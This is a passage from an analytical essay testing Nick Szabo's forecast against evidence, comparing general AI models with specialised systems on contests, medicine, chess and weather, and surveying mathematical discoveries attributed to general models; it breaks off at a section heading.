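The archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart (2018) call *Homo sapiens* a "generalist specialist", because the species as a whole lived in varied environments while particular groups specialised in some of them. By 12,000 years ago, people lived in deserts, tropical rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic. In Sri Lanka, for example, people hunted monkeys and giant squirrels in rainforest about 45,000 years ago.

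Roberts and Stewart argue that this set our species apart from other human relatives. Later finds have weakened that contrast. A jawbone identified in 2019 shows that Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, lived on the high Tibetan Plateau at least 160,000 years ago. But the description can fit our species even if it fits others too. It also fits a company that uses one general model to produce different specialists for different customers.

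Human success didn't make specialised organisms obsolete. Bacteria still outweigh people more than a thousand times over, and no person can catch insects in the dark as well as a bat. People took over some niches, created new ones such as farming, and left many more alone. A general AI could similarly become very important while specialised programs still did most of the world's computing.

The precedent is weaker evidence about competition with human experts. Seals adapted mostly through slow evolution, so they could not study a harpoon and invent a defence within a few years. The incumbents in Szabo's economy are people, who can learn from a successful newcomer, copy its methods and use general models themselves.

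## General models against purpose-built systems on the same tasks

In 2012 Szabo predicted that an AGI would be "extremely inferior" to existing algorithms at any particular task. Nobody can test this exactly until people agree that an AGI exists, but researchers have compared general models with purpose-built systems on the same problems in several fields. General models now match or beat the purpose-built systems in some fields and lose badly in others.

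### Competitive programming

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Hidden tests check the programs, and contestants can submit up to 50 times per problem. Each problem has several subtasks, so a program that handles only the easier cases still earns points.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers started with o1, a general model that reasons in writing before it answers, then trained it further on programming and wrote a contest strategy for it. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs, ran them on 256 test inputs that it had also generated, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted programs from the most promising groups.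 It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156.

OpenAI later tried o3, a newer general model, on the same six problems. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had learned in training to check its programs, without a strategy written by people. It often wrote a slow, simple program alongside the fast one and compared their answers.

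OpenAI had trained o3 for longer than o1-ioi, so the result doesn't show that generality itself helped. Ratings on the contest website CodeForces better separate the effect of specialising from that of further general training. The original o1 was rated 1,673, and o1-ioi with its full strategy reached 2,214, a gain of 541 points. The next general model, o3, reached 2,724, which is 1,051 points above o1.

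A specialised system has since beaten every human contestant. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best student scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students.

This is a smaller win over general models than it seems. An earlier version of Ultra-CC was trained on 477,642 worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model. With a single attempt at each IOI 2025 problem, that version got 50.7% of the points, compared with 55.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 66.0% for GLM 5.2, another general model.

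Ultra-CC did much better with more attempts. In each of five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to improve the next batch. This raised the earlier version's score from 304 points to 502. The strategy doesn't depend on anything specific to Nvidia's model, so GLM 5.2 might gain as much from it.

Specialised training helped small models most. Nvidia's Nano-CC uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and training on contest problems raised its score from 21.7% to 48.5%. That put it ahead of the 45.5% scored by the general model from which Nvidia made Ultra-CC, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time.

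### The mathematics olympiad

In July 2024, two purpose-built Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

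A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English and wrote their proofs within the students' time limit. Both scored 35, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems, so its entry wasn't purely general.

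The 2024 and 2025 scores are for different problems, so comparing systems within 2025 is more informative. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems that year, as did the general models. Aristotle's proofs had the advantage that a computer could check them.

In July 2026 a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Huawei's model did too, according to *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026), a report in the Bahraini newspaper البلاد. The olympiad can no longer rank the best systems, and researchers who want a harder test now use unsolved problems.

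### Clinical questions

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using medical literature. In June 2026, researchers led by NYU Langone Health published a comparison of both with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores. On 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the general models got 90.2% to 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians: the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100, and the two clinical products scored 62.6 and 61.3.

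The study's peer reviewers pointed out that both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and again preferred the general models. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, saying they had wanted access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by their results.

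The opposite result followed within weeks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. The general models could search the web. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. But researchers with no ties to the company analysed the data using a method fixed in advance.

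Where the questions came from may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their 620 real questions from OpenEvidence's users, and say the NYU team took theirs from an institution's version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably send each system the questions it is good at. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

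That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench, whose questions came from neither platform. On those questions, the NYU team used AI judges, while Feng's team used doctors. The doctors still preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. The results are so sensitive to the questions and the judges that neither kind of system has a secure lead.

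Specialised models do better on narrower medical tasks. One such task is matching terms in a medical record to entries in a standard medical vocabulary, where a plausible but nonexistent entry is useless. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models often invented entries and were less accurate than models built for the task.

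MedGemma, a small medical model that Google made from its general model Gemma 3, beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders in *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tests. But it scored 81.7% for writing management plans, against 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in that comparison.

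### Chess

Chess programs still beat general models easily. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated each model's rating on the scale of Lichess, a chess website, from 32 games against programs of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Even without the search, its network has a rating of 2987 on the same scale, a figure that Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) quotes. By the standard formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score

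1 / (1 + 10^(786/400)) ≈ 0.01,

or about one point in a hundred games. A full engine is stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) puts Stockfish, the strongest, at 3652 in April 2026, though on a list for computer programs whose numbers don't match those on Lichess.

General models have improved quickly at chess from a low base. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 had the best result, about 758. In late 2026, the website ChessBenchLLM rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. These ratings are rough, since Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at that setting. A model's rating also varies between tests. The website rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below the estimate by Bhaskar and colleagues.

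The same team built QUEEN, a hybrid that connects Leela's network to a small language model, which learned to interpret the network's internal signals and explain its moves in English. QUEEN reached 2697, far above the general models but 290 points below the network inside it, so converting the network's signals into words lost some playing strength. An early version that received a written list of the pieces instead of those signals lost all 32 games.

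General models still had an advantage at explaining. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 and QUEEN scored 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well their explanations used chess ideas such as forks and pins. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge.

### Protein structures and weather

Every two years, entrants in a competition called CASP predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. It beat other purpose-built methods by a wide margin. Researchers rarely run the equivalent contest with a general language model because the model would lose badly.

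A general language model can use specialised systems such as AlphaFold. In a 2025 project called the Virtual Lab, a team led from Stanford had several copies of GPT-4o plan the design of nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. The copies chose a set of specialised tools, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote the programs to connect them. Of the 92 designs the team tested, two bound better to recent variants of the virus. GPT-4o did the planning but relied on the specialised tools to predict each protein's shape.

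Weather forecasting was already highly specialised before AI. National weather services divide the atmosphere into cells and use the laws of physics to calculate how conditions in each will change. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast is a network with only 37 million parameters, trained on about forty years of weather records, and it made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. The European forecasting centre has run its own network alongside its physical model since February 2025.

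Networks that cover several related tasks also do well against purpose-built systems. Microsoft trained Aurora on many kinds of atmospheric data. After some further training, it beat existing systems at forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Aurora is broad for a weather model, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

A language model can use these networks to make a forecast. In 2025 a research project called Zephyrus gave language models access to weather data and a forecasting network. With these tools, the models answered many questions about the weather far more accurately than they did from text alone, but they did little better on the hardest tasks.

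### Tables of data

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each customer or patient. For years the best way to predict a missing column was usually to train a large set of decision trees on the table and spend hours adjusting the settings. Nothing the trees learn from one table carries over to the next.

TabPFN does apply what it learned in training to new tables. Hollmann and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in January 2025, trained a neural network on about 130 million artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. The network learned to predict hidden answers in each table from the visible rows. It now does the same for real tables in a single step, without further training.

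The *Nature* paper tested TabPFN on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where 1 is the best result for a table and 0 the worst, TabPFN averaged 0.939 at sorting rows into categories and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, one of the best tree methods, averaged 0.822 after four hours of tuning. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's original training, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards but was done once for all users.

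TabPFN can predict loan defaults, crop yields or hospital readmissions, but only when the data comes in a table. It contains no information about loans or crops. Its success is good evidence for Baxter's theory that learning many tasks together reduces the data each one needs. It's weaker evidence that general learners beat specialists, because decision trees also work on tables about any subject. TabPFN won because it started with better assumptions about how columns tend to be related.

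General language models have a different kind of prior knowledge, since they can read the column headings. A model that knows what "blood pressure" means can make a reasonable guess from a handful of patients. In 2023 experiments with a method called TabLLM, this knowledge made a language model competitive with trees when there were very few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the table grew.

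### The scores together

| Task | General model | Purpose-built system | Conditions | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, IOI 2024 problems | o3: 395.64 of 600 | o1-ioi: 213 | 50 submissions per problem; o3 newer, with more training | General |
| Programming, IOI 2025 problems | GLM 5.2: 66.0% | Ultra-CC, earlier version: 50.7% | One attempt per problem | General |
| Mathematics olympiad, 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 5 of 6 problems | Aristotle: 5 of 6 | Proofs in English against proofs in Lean | Level |
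| Medical exam questions, 2026 | 90.2% to 97.4% | OpenEvidence: 89.6%; UpToDate: 88.4% | Public questions, possibly seen in training | General |
| Accuracy on questions from OpenEvidence's users, 2026 | −21.1 to −1.5 | OpenEvidence: +24.7 | General models could search the web | Purpose-built |
| Chess, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201 | Leela's network: 2987 | No engine for Gemini, no search for Leela | Purpose-built |
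| Protein structure | Calls AlphaFold as a tool | AlphaFold 2: 92.4 of 100 (2020) | No direct contest | Purpose-built |
| Ten-day weather forecast | Calls a forecasting network as a tool | GraphCast: beat the physical model on 90% of measures (2023) | No direct contest | Purpose-built |
| Small tables, 2025 | TabPFN, general across tables only: 0.939 | CatBoost, tuned for each table: 0.822 | 2.8 seconds against 4 hours | TabPFN |

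### Unequal contests

Some tests are unfair to specialised models. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested language models on real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than general ones, partly because their developers had started from older general models. The test was therefore partly a comparison of new models with old ones. A fairer test would compare a general model with a copy of it trained further on medicine. MedGemma allows roughly this comparison. It did only slightly worse on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size, so in this case specialising reduced breadth only a little.

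Other tests are unfair to general models. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted a hospital's patient requests better than a general model with 7 billion. But only the small model had trained on the hospital's own records. HuatuoGPT-II, a model with broad medical training, also did worse than the small model. The task evidently depended on how this hospital sorted its requests, the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. A fairer test would first show a current general model some of the hospital's sorted requests.

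The systems being compared can also use different amounts of computation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which specialised clinical agents were modestly more accurate than language models used on their own, but produced more than ten times as much text. The language models might have closed the gap with the same amount of computation, for instance by answering each question ten times and taking the most common answer.

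AI judges add another source of error. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, although the doctors had ranked it last. Programming contests avoid this problem because hidden tests decide the score. Using new problems also keeps the answers out of the training data. IOI 2026 is therefore a more trustworthy test than an old medical exam.

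### What separates the wins from the losses

General models do best at tasks that people can state and answer in words, such as olympiad problems and clinical questions, but they do badly at some tasks of this kind. One line of text can describe a chess position completely, yet the version of QUEEN that received the whole board as text lost every game. General models are also poor at matching medical terms, even though that task is about words.

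The contents of the training data explain more. The web is full of worked solutions in mathematics and programming, but it doesn't contain a hospital's private rules for sorting requests. The clearest evidence comes from chess, where ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, at 1643. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has ratings between 378 and 523 when it reasons before moving, not far from a program that moves at random. GPT-5.5 is much better in most other ways, so its general ability evidently didn't carry over to chess. The older model probably saw more game records in training.

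Developers can fix this kind of weakness if they care enough about the task. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama language model trained on chess games reached an estimated rating of 2630, so the usual language model design is good enough for grandmaster-level chess. Most developers have little reason to train their models for chess when a free engine plays better.

A fast way to search or simulate a task helps any system that is allowed to use it, whether specialised or general. In chess, an engine can test a move by playing it out. Google DeepMind's Oran Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, while language models rely on recognising patterns. Chess contests usually don't let the language model use an engine. In programming, a general model can test its work by running the program, and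 o3 learned to do this. Specialists can also lead where simulation is slow. Simulating the physics of the atmosphere takes a lot of computation, and specialised weather networks took the lead partly because they avoid it.

The amount of computation each answer needs explains why some of the gaps are so large. GraphCast divides the world into about a million points and predicts 227 numbers at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. A ten-day forecast has 40 steps, so the full answer is

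1,038,240 × 227 × 40 ≈ 9.4 billion numbers.

GraphCast calculates all the numbers in a ten-day global weather forecast in under a minute. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need about three years to write them down, even if it already knew them all.

In chess the answer is a single move, but choosing it well takes a lot of calculation. Leela's network has 240 million parameters and processes the board's 64 squares together, so evaluating one position takes roughly 2 × 240 million × 64, or 30 billion, arithmetical operations. A language model that used 100 billion parameters for each word and wrote 10,000 words of reasoning before moving would need about 2 × 10^15 operations, enough for Leela's network to evaluate some 65,000 positions. The language model's size is an illustrative guess, but even if it were ten times too high, the same calculation would give about 6,500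 positions.

Proteins fit this explanation less neatly, because the training data and the network's design matter more than the length of the answer. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. At three coordinates each, its shape takes about 7,200 numbers to describe, which a language model could produce in a minute or two. The hard part is getting those numbers right, and AlphaFold learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures, using a network designed for the purpose.

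These explanations apply mainly to a general model working alone. A model that calls GraphCast only has to write a short request and read the part of the forecast it needs, so it gets the specialist's accuracy without doing the calculation itself. The Zephyrus experiments suggest that it is still at a disadvantage in choosing the right tool and interpreting the result. A general model that can write and run programs might also build its own specialist, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the logic solvers.

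### How the results fit Szabo's forecast

Szabo's prediction holds up well for chess, weather and proteins, where a general model working alone is extremely inferior. It's hard to see how writing out words could ever compete in weather forecasting. The prediction also holds for matching medical terms and sorting one hospital's requests, but the gaps are smaller and a better-prepared general model might close some of them.

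But Szabo's claim was about any particular task, and the olympiad results contradict it. General models matched Aristotle in mathematics and beat o1-ioi in programming. On clinical questions, general models and specialised products have each come out ahead in a serious study, and on the medical exam the weakest general model scored within a percentage point of the better clinical product. If future general models are more capable than today's, Szabo's forecast should fit them less well on tasks like these.

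Szabo could reply that he was describing a much later world, in which specialised software had taken over nearly all work. The specialised systems in these contests are often only a few years old, and many are language models with extra training. Perhaps general models do well only where nobody has yet built a mature specialised system. Chess and weather support this, because programmers have worked on both since around 1950. Mathematics doesn't support it, because researchers have also written programs to prove theorems since the 1950s, and none of those programs came close to a gold medal on the full olympiad before 2024.

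## What general models have discovered that experts and existing algorithms had not

Szabo thought a newcomer would add one or a handful of algorithms to the quadrillions already running. The most direct test of whether a general model can find anything new is to give it problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve. Olympiad problems and medical exams can't test this because their answers are already known. By December 2026, general models had solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems, mostly in mathematics, but much of that work built on methods that specialists had published.

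### Faster ways to multiply matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw graphics or run neural networks. The school method takes eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Two of his seven products are

a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂,

where a₁₂ is the number in row 1, column 2 of A. They add up to a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right number in the answer. Strassen uses both products again in other parts of the answer, and this saves a multiplication. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as four 2-by-2 blocks then gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

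Anyone can check a method for multiplying matrices by multiplying out the brackets, but there are too many possible methods to try them all. In 2022 DeepMind built AlphaTensor solely to search for these methods. AlphaTensor treats the search as a single-player game, which it learns to play by reinforcement learning. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

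Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, gave the job to a more general system. AlphaEvolve puts Google's Gemini 2.0 language models inside a search loop:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which scores any program the system produces.
2. The language models read some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
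4. A database stores the results, and the loop returns to step 2.

To find faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve started with a standard search program and rewrote it until it searched much better. The new programs found methods that beat the best known ones for 14 matrix sizes. For 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, they found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. The saving grows when a computer applies the method repeatedly to larger matrices. For n-by-n matrices, the new method takes about n^2.79 multiplications, compared with about n^2.81 for Strassen's.

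The same system attempted more than 50 other mathematical problems, such as how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm, a kind of system Szabo knew well. In one paper, it set about twenty records. Szabo credited John Koza's two decades of work with about as many inventions, though a new record is often a smaller achievement than an invention. Koza's systems changed programs at random, which usually breaks them, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes that a programmer might try.

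Szabo's complaint about simulations still applies. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. Setting up a problem can also take a lot of expert work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Specialised programs have since broken many more matrix records using flip graphs. A flip-graph search starts from a correct way to multiply two matrices and makes random changes that keep it correct, until one of them saves a multiplication. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) describes the progress on 5-by-5 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor had found a method that needs 96 multiplications. The first flip-graph search got stuck at 97 when it started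 from the school method, but easily reached 95 when it started from AlphaTensor's. Other researchers then reached 94 by building up from 2-by-2 matrices, without using AlphaTensor's method. A later version that exploits symmetry reached 93, which AlphaEvolve matched but didn't beat.

After AlphaEvolve beat the specialists of its day on several matrix sizes, Kauers and Wood improved the methods for about thirty more, in some cases by starting from AlphaEvolve's results. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, Perminov (2026) improved the methods for 79 sizes with a program that can run on a laptop. Perminov also notes that methods discovered by AI often contain fractions or complex numbers, which make them slower on real hardware.

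### A learning rule designed by a machine

A program that learns by trial and error needs an update rule, which determines how it changes after each reward. Researchers usually design these rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an automatic alternative. The team replaced the rule with a neural network that started with random numbers, so it was useless at first. They had many agents learn games by following it, calculated how small changes to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusted the rule in the direction that improved performance.

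One version of the rule, developed on 57 Atari games, also worked without further adjustment on two sets of games not used in its development. A second version, developed on more environments, worked on others such as the dungeon game NetHack. The rules did better than the best hand-designed ones on some tests and were competitive on others.

This is a discovery about learning, where Szabo expected existing algorithms to stay ahead. But the system that made it was specialised: it could produce only update rules for reinforcement learning. It also relied on games, which a computer can simulate perfectly. Szabo thought no shortcut could speed up the improvement of a learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues did have to run the agents to score each rule, but each run also guided the search by showing which way to change the rule.

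### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can give five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

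eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI solved the problem with a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search for proofs. But a mathematician who examined the work told Scientific American that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

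It can be hard to tell whether a model has discovered a result or remembered it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems, but those solutions were already in published papers. The 1946 conjecture was different because nobody had disproved it before, even if parts of the argument were in print.

A later result looks less like a combination of known ideas. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial functions that move points in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches the space around a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function never sends two points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable to find a three-dimensional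 function that meets this condition but does send two points to the same place. Specialists had missed it for decades, although checking it takes only ordinary algebra.

Quanta Magazine reports that a language model also found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere. Such a structure labels the points in each small patch of the sphere with three complex numbers, so that the labels fit together where patches overlap. Mathematicians had been trying since 1947 to find one or prove that none exists.

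Such discoveries need not be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI published a model's solutions to ten open problems, in subjects from coding theory to quantum complexity. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices, or about $200 each. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a version of each argument in Lean, a proof-checking language.

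### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest.

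OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found the proof. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, running on an internal general model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote some 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in that time. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The computing cost several million dollars.

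People made some important choices. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

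According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the central method came from two specialists, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most researchers in the field were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, but these two worked without them. They layered infinitely many smooth flows into one flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that wasn't smooth. The AI supplied the missing step, which was to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

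Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year working with Alpöge on closely related problems, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. OpenAI admits it started its project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

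The dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to a general learner. If the agents had benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, they would have had expert help beyond what was in print. Even if they hadn't, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished work. If they decide they can't, future models will learn less from specialists.

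Experts using AI then went further. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The proof doesn't show that experts were essential, since OpenAI's agents had already solved the Euler problem without an outside force.

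### Hundreds of results at once

In its next release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), notes that most problems got only a single prompt. By contrast, experts spent months preparing problems for AlphaEvolve.

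The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the others within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

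A count of 372 gives a small gap the same weight as a famous conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that avoids this by sorting them into tiers according to how significant mathematicians think they are. Still, no human mathematician works at research level in so many subjects. If Szabo were right, a general model that tried 4,000 problems from specialist fields should have solved almost none of them.

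### Exotic spheres

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between their points is continuous in both directions, and the same smooth structure if such a map is also smooth in both directions. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which have the sphere's topology but a different smooth structure.

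To show that two spaces don't match smoothly, mathematicians calculate an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that do. This spares them from checking every possible map. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool first developed for studying knots. A second proof counts solutions to equations for objects called monopoles. The Lean version follows the second proof and covers one exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spheres.

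Here too, specialists had supplied a plan. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, writes that the Khovanov proof follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician. It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, but the three had not found the exotic spheres themselves. Morrison is now organising a Lean version of this proof too, and has invited readers to help write it with their own AI systems.

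### Seeds and ciphers

General models have also found facts that people had lost. Many websites use elliptic-curve cryptography to secure their connections. US standards for it specify curves, each generated from a "seed" number. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

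An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a joke phrase, so human searchers looked for the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

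Finding the answer depended more on a better guess about where to look than on a better search. The searchers had been exploring the wrong set of possibilities, joke phrases, and there are countless numbers of those. A clock that counts in seconds gives only about 31.5 million starting points a year, and a computer can quickly try them all.

Historical ciphers are a similar case. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reported that the engineer Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. A solution to a long enough cipher is easy to check, because a wrong key almost never produces sensible text.

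These successes fit Wei Dai's reply to Szabo about missing specialists. Old ciphers each have their own quirks, few people work on them, and nobody would earn much by writing a program to decipher a single letter from 1809.

### Where the models fell short

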